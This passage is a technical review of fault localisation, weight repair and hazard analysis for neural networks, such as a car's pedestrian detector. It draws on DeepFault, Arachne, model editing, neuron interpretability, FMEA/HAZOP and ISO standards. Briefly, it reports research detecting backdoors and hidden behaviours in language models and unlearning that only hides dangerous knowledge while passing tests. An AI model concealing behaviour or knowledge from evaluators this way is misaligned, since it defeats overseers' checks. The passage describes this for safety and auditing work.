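The last step is to intervene. If the engineer switches off h₂ at (−1, 4), the scores become 0.4 for braking and −0.1 for continuing, so the car brakes. If the engineer switches off h₁ instead, the car still drives on. So h₂ causes the wrong decision, but it can't simply be removed, because without it the scores at (−1, 2) are tied at zero.

It is tempting to conclude that h₂ has a bad weight. That is a separate claim, and it needs separate evidence.

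| Claim | Evidence needed | Braking network |
|---|---|---|
| The activity of h₂ correlates with the failure | Records of passing and failing inputs | Yes, if the threshold is high enough |
| Changing h₂ changes the decision | An intervention on h₂ | Yes, the car brakes |
| A weight of h₂ had the wrong value | A standard for what that weight should be | No such standard exists |

One of the eight single-weight repairs found earlier, raising the weight from x₂ to h₁, leaves h₂ exactly as it was.

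### DeepFault and suspicious paths

Eniser and colleagues tried three suspicion scores on six small classifiers, three for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. They used an indirect test because nobody knew which neurons in these networks were bad, if any were. They took correctly classified images and altered the pixels slightly to raise the activity of the most suspicious neurons. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy on altered images for four of the networks, with ten neurons targeted. Low accuracy means the targeted neurons had a strong influence.

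| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 hidden layers | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 hidden layer | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On the digits, all three scores picked out neurons that mattered far more than randomly chosen ones, but D* did no better than chance on the photographs.

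Eniser and colleagues infer from these results that the suspicious neurons have insufficiently trained weights. The experiment doesn't show this, because it changed the images, not the weights. Suppose a neuron correctly detects the closed loop at the top of a 9. Changing a picture of a 4 to excite this neuron could make the network answer "9", even if nothing is wrong with the neuron.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) argue in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that scoring neurons one at a time overlooks how a problem spreads from layer to layer. Their method uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the most relevant neurons in each layer, links them into paths, and scores the paths. It then alters an image in stages, so that each neuron on a suspicious path stays active while the next one switches on. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%,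 compared with 89.90% for DeepFault.

A version of the method that excites the neurons without these stages reached only 60.61%. The two versions got their best results with different suspicion scores, but the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the images are altered, and so is a poor measure of how well the method locates faults.

Hashemifar and colleagues themselves point out that a misclassification does not necessarily mean there is a bug, since no network classifies everything correctly. They also list the causes of eight common symptoms, such as neurons that never activate. Nearly all of these causes are in the training, such as unsuitable data or a learning rate that is too high. An engineer who traced a symptom to a neuron would still have to change the training to fix the cause.

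### Repair by changing selected weights

If localisation finds weights that strongly influence failures, changing them might repair the network, whether or not they were the original problem. Arachne is a well-known tool that does this, and *FairFLRep* (2025), which adapts the approach to fairness, describes how it works. Arachne takes some inputs that the network gets right and some that it gets wrong, and considers only the last layer's weights to keep the search small. For each weight, it computes the gradient loss, which measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the error, and the forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. It keeps the weights for which no other weight scores higher on both measures, then searches for better values for them.

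In the braking network at (−1, 4), the two output weights on h₂ have the largest gradients because h₂ is 3.5 and h₁ is only 0.5. Of these two, the weight 0.9 passes on the larger signal, 3.15 compared with 2.1, so Arachne's criteria would select it. Lowering it to 0.7 does correct the failure. That makes it a convenient weight to change, but changing any one of seven others would also correct the failure.

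Wrong behaviour is harder to trace to particular weights in larger networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. It used separate images for repair, for choosing the best repaired version and for the final test, because some earlier studies had repaired networks with part of the test set. We can use the accuracies and repair rates it reports for Arachne to estimate how many test images changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

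| Data set | Test images | Wrong before repair | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 105 | 13 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 689 | 37 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10S (part colour, part grey) | 10,000 | 3,446 | 148 | 163 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7,075 | 24 | 29 |

Arachne introduced about as many mistakes as it removed, or slightly more. Results varied widely between the three runs of each experiment, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little. The low number of corrections on ImageNet fits the study's wider pattern of repair working less well on larger networks.

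Arachne was not unusually bad for a method that changes selected neurons. On average, such methods lowered accuracy by 1.01% relative to the original network, while methods that worked on the whole network, mostly by retraining it on better-chosen data, raised it by 0.17%. You and colleagues suggest that changing a few neurons disrupts how they work with the rest. No method in the study made the best repairs and improved accuracy while preserving robustness, fairness and the decisions that users had come to rely on.

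For a safety engineer, which images a repair fixes or breaks matters more than how many. A repair that fixed 24 confusions between dog breeds but caused 29 missed pedestrians would be a disaster, yet accuracy would barely change. DISTRREP, another method in the comparison, searches for a separate patch for each kind of mistake and combines the patches according to risk. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecoverLite, which looks for weights that affected the failing inputs but not the passing ones, and scores a repair higher for keeping passing inputs correct. Both methods need someone to specify which decisions matter, and neither can protect a decision missing from its examples.

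### Repairs with a proof

Some tools guarantee that a repair works on specified inputs. The braking network shows how this is possible. Let p be the weight from h₁ to the brake score minus its weight to the continue score, now 1.0, and let q be the same difference for h₂, now −0.3. The car brakes when ph₁ + qh₂ is positive. If the right action has to win by at least 0.1 at all five inputs, then

p + q ≥ 0.1

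1.25p ≥ 0.1

1.25p + 1.75q ≥ 0.1

2q ≤ −0.1

0.5p + 3.5q ≥ 0.1

These conditions are linear, so linear programming finds the smallest total change in the weights that satisfies them all. That change leaves p at 1.0 and raises q to about −0.114, for instance by lowering the 0.9 weight to 0.714.

The guarantee covers only these five inputs. At (−1, 3) the repaired car continues, and nobody specified whether it should. Unlike a search such as Arachne's, the method can also prove that no repair exists. If the engineer adds the case of the bus moving off from a traffic light, where the inputs are again (−1, 4) but the car should continue, the conditions contradict each other and the program reports no solution. The engineer then knows to examine the inputs rather than change the weights.

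In a hidden layer, changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off, so the conditions are no longer linear. PRDNN, a provable repair tool, uses a modified network architecture so that linear programming can still solve the problem (Sun, Chen and colleagues, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, 2026). PRDNN looks for the smallest repair within a single layer, according to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). Sun and colleagues report that provable methods often struggle with large networks and may work only with certain activation functions. In the comparison by You and colleagues, one constraint-solving method ran out of memory on a network with 249 layers.

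### Editing one fact in a language model

Model editing is a repair with a very narrow target, such as making a language model name a different city as the home of a museum. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. The key is the pattern of activations that the museum's name produces, and the value carries the facts about it. The simplest edit that makes the layer return a new value v is

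W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Their method adds a correction that steers the change away from keys that other text often uses.

The simple formula works on the braking network too. At (−1, 4) the key is (0.5, 3.5) and the output is 2.5 for braking and 3.05 for continuing. If the engineer asks for these two scores to be swapped, the formula changes the output weights from 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9 to 0.822, 0.754, −0.222 and 0.746, and the car brakes. However, the scores at (−1, 2) are now 1.508 for braking and 1.492 for continuing, so the car also brakes there, where it should continue. This happens because the keys for the two inputs point in similar directions, so an edit for one also changes the scores for the other. If the engineer asks for braking to lead by only 0.1 at (−1, 4), the change is small enough that the car still continues at (−1, 2).

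Damage can be much larger in practice. In tests by You and colleagues, Editable Training, which trains a network to make later edits easy, cut accuracy by more than 10% on three of five data sets.

Before editing, Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that store a fact. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the model's representation of the museum's name until the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations one place at a time. The places where this brought back the right city were mostly in the middle layers, which suggests the fact is stored there.

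Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. They could edit a fact even in layers where tracing had found little sign of it. In one of several variants of the task, the tracing results helped somewhat to predict whether an edit would succeed, but knowing which layer had been edited was still a far better predictor.

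In the braking network, the interventions traced the failure to h₂, but changing a weight of h₁ corrected it. This can happen because information passes through many places on its way to the output, and an edit at any of them can override it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) challenge the broader conclusion that location is irrelevant. They used a more detailed analysis than causal tracing to find which parts of a model look up facts, and edited only those parts. These edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the old fact into the model. The two results are compatible, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer. Edits in many locations may be able to do that, but fewer locations may allow a lasting change.

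### Which neurons have a clear job

These methods would all be easier to trust if engineers knew what each neuron does. For years most interpretability researchers thought it was hopeless to work this out in language models, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

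In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that rejects this view. Cammarata divides each neuron's activity into two "neuron poles", one positive and one negative, and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in another model.

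Much of that jump comes from better tools and newer models, but some of it depends on definitions. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and explains that the share changes with how weak an activation can be and still count, and with what counts as one job. For example, a "Titanic" neuron responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests the idea by intervention. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage as opposed to random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

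Independent work partly supports them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be traced using about as few neurons as features extracted by a second model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

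Their example of a neuron with a clear function shows why this doesn't settle where a fault lies. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An engineer who weakened this neuron to correct a wrong answer about the software might damage the answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

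The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, using the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. An analyst could understand every one of those neurons and still have trouble following what they do together.

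*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports an opposing result for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Patterns of activity across many neurons explained the network more completely than single neurons did, and were easier for people to understand. Cammarata attributes the untidy neurons of another early classifier to architectural flaws that later designs removed, so the AlexNet result may not apply to newer networks.

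There is good evidence that many neurons in current language models have an identifiable function, which partly achieves what Kurd and Kelly wanted. But this falls short of a specification, because an engineer who knows that a neuron adds "John" still doesn't know how strongly it should do so, let alone what each of its thousands of incoming weights should be.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break whole models down into understandable parts, but it now concentrates on work that can help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include a concern that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its written reasoning, and a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour. Those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a question about its activity on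 that occasion and seldom about one bad weight. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Comparing with a good copy

An engineer can say more about a weight's value if there is another version of the network that behaves properly. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor, so that a small sticker makes a classifier read any road sign as a stop sign. Sun and colleagues run a clean model and the compromised one on the same image with the sticker, and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer in both. They then change the neurons whose contributions differ most. On a score that combines repair with preserved accuracy, their method beat the best rival by up to 10.56% at removing backdoors, and accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. (A developer who already has a clean model may prefer simply to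 use it.)

NeuRecover, the tool from which NeuRecoverLite derives, searches the network's training history for a version that classified the image correctly and compares it with the current one. You et al. could not run it on one of their networks because successive versions differed too little for the tool to identify the neurons responsible.

With language models, the good copy can be the version from before the last round of training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron before and after that training, which helps an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model can pass a test of the new behaviour while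 the old one can still be recovered.

These comparisons find what changed between two versions, so they can't find a shortcoming that both share. The braking network's failure to brake at (−1, 4) is one such shortcoming, because every version has had it.

A bit flip in memory is the only case here in which an engineer can establish both that a particular weight causes the wrong behaviour and that its value is wrong. When the weight 0.8 becomes −0.48, the car no longer brakes at (1, 2). Restoring the weight makes it brake again, and the release file confirms that 0.8 is the correct value.

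## Analysing function, data and process

A network can miss pedestrians even when all its weights are intact. To find out how, an analyst has to list something other than weights. In clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469, ISO/IEC (2024) names the element, the function and the process as the three levels at which FMEA applies. A worksheet of stored weights is an element-level FMEA. At the functional level, the analyst lists the network's tasks and the ways each one can go wrong. At the process level, the analyst lists the steps people take to build the network.

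A fatal accident shows what can go wrong at these other levels. On 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that the car's sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that the manufacturer, Volvo, had installed, and Uber's own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. The paper mentions no corrupt memory. If engineers had injected bit flips into this car's networks, the unstable classifications would have been part of the reference output.

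### Seven ways to miss a pedestrian

A car's decision software cannot independently check the picture of the surroundings it receives from the perception software. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) therefore look for hazards at the point where the perception software passes this picture on. They started from the original HAZOP guide words, dropped "before" and "after" as irrelevant, and defined the rest for perception. Seven of their ten guide words describe ways to miss or misjudge a pedestrian who is there.

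| Guide word | What the car reports |
|---|---|
| No | An empty road |
| Less | Two people, when five are crossing |
| Part of | The person in front, but not the one half hidden behind |
| Other than | A signpost instead of a person |
| Reverse | A person walking away, who is really approaching |
| Late | The person, but too late to brake |
| Intermittent | The person in some images but not others, or a class that keeps changing |

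The remaining words, "more", "as well as" and "early", cover false objects and needless reactions. For instance, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry.

"Intermittent" is an addition to the traditional set, and it fits the Tempe accident closely. Whenever Uber's software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of that object's movement. At one point it predicted that Herzberg would move along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. Molloy and McDermid also count her identification as "late", because it came only 1.2 seconds before impact.

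The analyst applies the words to one driving scenario at a time, because the same error can be harmless in one scenario and fatal in another. In a photograph of a level crossing, a detector missed three people partly hidden by trees or by another person. Molloy and McDermid judge that the car's behaviour would arguably still have been safe, since the detector found the person most at risk.

Classification FMEA, which Salay and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the classes a network can output. ISO/IEC mentions it in clause 11.5.3 as a specialised technique for perception systems that classify objects. For example, a detector with four classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car and empty road) has twelve failure modes, because each class can be mistaken for three others. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for empty road, the car doesn't brake. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist,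 the car probably still brakes but may predict that the person will move faster. If it mistakes empty road for a pedestrian, the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind may run into it.

Such a table is complete for single confusions between the listed classes, much as a list of bit flips is complete for single bits. An analyst using it could still have missed the Tempe problem, because "pedestrian reported as cyclist" looks like a mild failure unless they know from the design of the tracking software that a change of class erases the person's movement history.

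A functional analysis also gives little information about causes. In Molloy and McDermid's worked tables for lane centring and cruise control, the same few causes recur in almost every row: a malfunctioning sensor, a value out of range, or "incorrect interpretation" of the data. In a neural network, incorrect interpretation could result from too few training images, a mistaken label or a poor choice of classes, and each needs a different remedy.

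### From a cause to an unsafe action

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the steps that lead to an "incorrect interpretation". He adapts the chain of fault, error and failure that Avižienis and colleagues described. A cause, such as a limitation in the training data, leaves the network with an insufficiency. The insufficiency produces a wrong output only when the network receives an input that exposes it, which Burton calls a triggering condition. This becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate and the system acts unsafely.

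For the missed pedestrian, the cause might be a training set with few people pushing bicycles. The insufficiency is that the network recognises people mainly by the outline of someone walking freely. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is the triggering condition, and "no pedestrian" is the wrong output. If the car compares the camera with its radar and brakes, the wrong output does not lead to hazardous behaviour.

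An analyst can enter this chain in a table that resembles an FMEA. Burton gives an example for pedestrian detection, which includes these two entries for people the network fails to detect:

| Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of how large a change the network tolerates |
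| Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification; limits on how much of the training people can supervise | Balanced training set | Comparison with data from other sensors |

The analyst must also give each measure a metric that shows whether it works. Burton warns that later processing often catches false detections more easily than missed detections. A developer may therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer people.

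The chain needs a definition of failure, and "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Burton writes the requirement as a contract:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here M(i) is the system's output, A is a set of assumptions about the situation, and G is the guarantee. For example, A could be that the person is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and G that the car reports the person in at least one of any three consecutive images. The car breaks this contract only if it misses the person three times in a row. If the car misses someone who is 60% hidden, the contract still holds, even though the person is in danger. An analyst can find this problem only by questioning A, because the network would pass every test against the contract.

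No real detector meets its guarantee every time, so Burton replaces "every input" with a minimum probability:

Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G hold ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds ≥ AC

P(i) is how often the input occurs on the road, and AC is the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows P exactly, so developers count failures in a test set, which treats every test image as equally likely. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and a tenth of the test images show night scenes. The measured failure rate is then 0.29%. If the car meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, the true rate is 0.86%, about three times higher, although the network and its weights are the same.

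In 2022 Burton urged the committees then writing standards for AI to refer to a causal model. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, now proposes one for the car industry. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, to cover insufficiencies. Clause 6.7 covers fault models and causal models together, with separate parts on the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and classifying errors by their effect on safety.

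Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of AI systems, and ISO describes the approach as focused on insufficiencies. The clause includes both the choice of analysis technique and analysis based on test results. Analysis based on test results suits trained networks, because a developer often learns of an insufficiency only when a test fails and then has to work back to its cause. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope and takes place at the level of the whole vehicle. An engineer who follows the document therefore starts with hazards already identified, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian.

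### Looking for gaps in the data

Developers can also use the hazard list to inspect the data. According to ISO/IEC, they can specify the attributes that images relevant to each risk should have and check that the test set contains such images. They then check whether the other attributes of those images are skewed. For example, the test set may contain many pedestrians at night, but all on well-lit city streets. Developers can fill such a gap with new recordings or simulated scenes, or remove some images to restore the balance.

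Even a large dataset can contain few examples of some combinations of attributes. Suppose that in a set of 50,000 labelled pedestrians, one in ten appears at night, one in a hundred is pushing a bicycle and one in fifty is in snow. If these attributes are independent, the set contains about 50 people pushing bicycles at night, only about one of them in snow. Even if the detector finds all 50, its miss rate for such people could still be as high as about 6%.

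Labelling images is expensive, so developers sometimes compare the outputs of two models instead. ISO/IEC warns that this is unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data if both models were trained on data from the same source. For example, if neither was trained on images of a person pushing a bicycle at night, both may classify a road with such a person on it as empty.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set almost as a product, with requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Clause 11.4.3 covers a safety analysis of the data set and comes before the clause on data set requirements. This order is sensible because developers can then specify, for example, recordings of bicycles at night before data collection starts.

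All these checks depend on someone naming the right attributes. ISO/IEC acknowledges that it is hard to define every kind of pedestrian, giving a person in a wheelchair as an example. If "pushing a bicycle" is not on the list of attributes, a count by light and weather may look balanced even when the data includes nobody pushing a bicycle.

### Following the pedestrian through the development process

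A gap in the data can usually be traced to an earlier step, where somebody did not request the images or did not notice that they never arrived. ISO/IEC recommends process FMEA, which manufacturers use to analyse production steps, for finding sources of bias and limitation in training, but covers it in only a few lines. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, April 2025) presents a much more detailed version, with a template that developers can download.

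They divide development into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing the data; training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model; and studying feedback from service. For each step they list three to six potential failures, 37 in all, with possible safeguards. Here is how some of these failures apply to the case of a person pushing a bicycle at night.

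| Step | Failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Nobody asks for such images | Clear definition of the problem; advice from domain experts |
| Ingest data | Camera and laser readings are out of step, so the person appears in two places | Time stamps and synchronisation |
| Analyse model | One overall score hides the misses | Several metrics; study of individual errors |
| Validate model | Test images derive from the training images | Independently collected test set |
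| Study feedback | Nobody notices misses on the road | Monitoring for drift; safety indicators |

The analyst scores each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Failures with higher numbers get attention first.

Process FMEA can reveal a cause of failure before the network exists, which testing can't do. But the analyst can't tell whether a particular lapse in the process will lead to a missed pedestrian. A network might cope well with a slightly unbalanced data set, or fail badly because of it.

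Some of the safeguards that Schmitt and colleagues suggest would not remove the fault they are meant to address. For delays that leave a model with outdated data, they suggest automatic checks of data quality, which would not make the data arrive sooner. For an unsuitable algorithm, they suggest tuning its settings, which would leave the same algorithm in place. Their list of steps also has no separate entry for labelling, although preprocessing includes a method for cleaning up bad labels. A team that follows the template row by row could therefore miss a consistent labelling error, such as annotators marking people pushing bicycles as bicycles.

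### One analysis at three levels

Labelling has its own place in HILLS, a method that Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues presented in Vienna in July 2022 in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They applied HAZOP separately to the whole system, the development of the network and the network's interior. Their case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and the object detector YOLO to find a dock. They divided the system into eleven parts, or nodes, and combined guide words with the properties of each.

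| Level | Finding for the underwater vehicle | Equivalent for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| System | "No action" because no sensor data arrives; the vehicle follows an erratic path | The camera sends no image and the car drives on |
| Development | "Wrong label" because people make mistakes; accuracy falls | Annotators mark a person pushing a bicycle as a bicycle |
| Interior of the network | "Wrong extracting" because of an unsuitable setting; the output is wrong | The early layers lose the outline of a distant person |

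At the lower levels, Qi and colleagues redefined "part of", "less" and "more" to refer to data and settings. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" is for deliberate attacks, such as contaminating the training data, and "incapable" is for data that nobody can label.

The bottom level comes closest to an analysis of weights. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node, while larger networks are divided into blocks that do a recognisable job, such as extracting features. These units are more meaningful than a single weight, but the analyst has the same difficulty as before, because nobody has specified which features a block should extract. "Wrong extracting" can therefore only mean that the final output was wrong. Several of the remedies are general design advice, such as adding layers or choosing a better learning rate. Qi and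 colleagues expect the higher levels to be easier to deal with, and they let the team stop before reaching the interior if it has already found and mitigated every hazard.

Hazards at different levels need to be connected, because a wrong label matters only if it leads to an unsafe action. One suggestion is to look for matching guide words across levels. For example, "no localisation" at one level may explain "no action" at another. Another suggestion is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability on each link. Experts would have to supply those probabilities, and the numbers in the published example are only illustrative.

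### Risk scores and layers of protection

Britain's Health and Safety Executive funded a similar adaptation for factories. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conference presentation, applies it to a small driverless vehicle that carries parts between machines and must avoid people. The slides do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy. The HAZOP has new guide words, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Using "misinterpretation", for example, the analyst finds that the vehicle might mistake a reflective floor for open space and hit someone.

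The FMEA lists the missed pedestrian as a failure of the vision system to interpret its surroundings, caused by new lighting conditions or unusual poses. Chambers scores it 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for a product of 315, the highest of four examples. Contaminated training data scores 216, and an attack on the sensors scores 160 despite having the highest severity score, 10.

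Such rankings are sensitive to the analyst's scores. If another analyst gave the vision failure 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, its score would be 135 and it would drop from first place to last. The slides cite no measurements behind the scores, so there is no obvious way to settle such a disagreement. For a weight fault, engineers can at least measure how often a flip changes the output.

Chambers also uses layer of protection analysis, in which the analyst multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path once in ten years. Four safeguards stand in the way: anomaly detection in the AI, which fails one time in 10; a conventional safety laser scanner, one in 100; a separate collision avoidance system that uses laser ranging, one in 100; and physical barriers, one in 10. The expected frequency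 of a collision is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ a year

This is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁶. But if the anomaly detector learned from the same images as the vision system, it may fail on the same people. If the analysis gives the detector no credit, the result is 10⁻⁶, which only just meets the target. If the separate AI collision avoidance system shares the weakness too, the result is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Chambers warns that analysts cannot assume that the layers are independent. The conventional scanner is valuable because it does not depend on training data.

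The assessment left out hardware faults, so it would not replace a weight fault analysis of the same vehicle.

### Treating the network as an oracle

In a paper published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Ladkin asks what a hazard analyst needs to know about a network that nobody can interpret. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that draws conclusions from that knowledge. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the rest of the system consults. The analyst then needs a list of the queries the system sends to the model and an argument that the answers to those queries are accurate.

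This gives a practical way to examine the missed pedestrian. One question is whether anyone is within braking distance. If the tracking software also depends on whether an object's class has changed, the detector must be accurate about that too, and a test that only counts detected people is not enough.

Ladkin also distinguishes precise subjects, in which every question has a definite answer, from vague ones. Whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist is a vague question, and more training images will not settle it. The developers have to decide how the car should treat such a person, so this is a specification problem.

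The oracle picture does not fit systems in which a neural network issues commands instead of answering questions. NASA tested one such system, a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls, partly to compensate for damaged control surfaces. ISO/IEC says the algorithm "does not play a functional safety role", but a controller like NASA's is central to safety. Ladkin concludes that the analyst needs evidence that such a controller is accurate on every input within its operating range. The paper leaves open how to turn that requirement into a figure for risk.

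TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) reports that ISO and IEC approved work on TS 22440, the companion to the draft revision of IEC 61508, in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026. If TS 22440 describes AI systems the same way TR 5469 does, adaptive controllers will remain poorly covered.

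### How well do the methods work?

Unlike a program that flips every bit, a list of guide words has no proof of completeness, and comparing the published lists suggests that each has gaps. The traditional list of functional prompts in IET omits "intermittent", the word that fits Tempe best. Molloy and McDermid's list has no word for a deliberate attack, while Qi and colleagues' list has "perturbed". Neither list has "overconfidence" or "drift", which Chambers includes. An analyst could merge all the lists, but would then spend more time on duplicates. Molloy and McDermid already found that "no", "less" and "part of" overlap for perception.

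More words would not help a team that lacks the relevant knowledge. IET recommends including a data scientist, who may recognise failure modes the other participants have never encountered. Someone who knows the tracking software would be just as useful for the Tempe case.

There is little evidence on whether analysts agree, and none of these papers reports a trial in which separate teams analysed the same system. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. Their method of linking levels works only if the words match. Even careful analysts make mistakes, as in one of Molloy and McDermid's tables, where the entry for "less" lane curvature describes a report of more curvature than there is.

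These papers also don't show that their methods find hazards that other methods miss. Qi and colleagues found labelling errors at the development level that were absent from their system-level tables, so their levels complement each other, but an experienced team using ordinary HAZOP might have thought of labelling anyway. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, and Burton's table is only a worked example.

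Molloy and McDermid answer the objection that competent designers would find such problems without help. They point out that perception failures keep reaching cars on the road, which is good evidence that current practice misses hazards. It is weaker evidence for their guide words, because they chose the words partly by studying those same failures. The Tempe crash, for example, illustrates the guide word "intermittent" well but can't be used to test it.

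A fair test of the method would use teams who did not know which failures had later occurred. Even two independent teams would allow a rough estimate of how many hazards were missed. If one team found 40 hazards, the other found 30, and 20 appeared on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 60. The teams found 50 between them, which leaves about ten undiscovered. If both teams used the same guide words, they would tend to miss the same hazards, and the true total would probably be higher than 60.

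Until someone runs such trials, the argument for each method is that it makes an analyst examine a particular kind of problem. An analyst can reasonably start with the functional analysis, because it identifies which errors are dangerous, and then look for their causes in the memory, data, operating conditions and specification.

| Problem | Example | Analysis that can find it | Main limitation |
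|---|---|---|---|
| Weight corruption | A flipped bit lowers the score for "pedestrian" | Weight fault model with fault injection; checksums and error-correcting codes in service | Treats the trained network's output as correct |
| Data gap | Almost no training images show people pushing bicycles at night | Safety analysis of the data set; process FMEA of the steps that request, collect and label data | Covers only the attributes and steps that someone listed |
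| Unfamiliar input | A person in a bulky costume crosses the road | Perception guide words applied to foreseeable scenarios; detection of unusual inputs and monitoring in service for the rest | Nobody can foresee every case, and monitoring may find one only after a miss |
| Wrong specification | The requirement ignores people who are more than half hidden | Hazard analysis of the whole vehicle; review of the assumptions and of the questions put to the network | Tests against the same requirement will pass |
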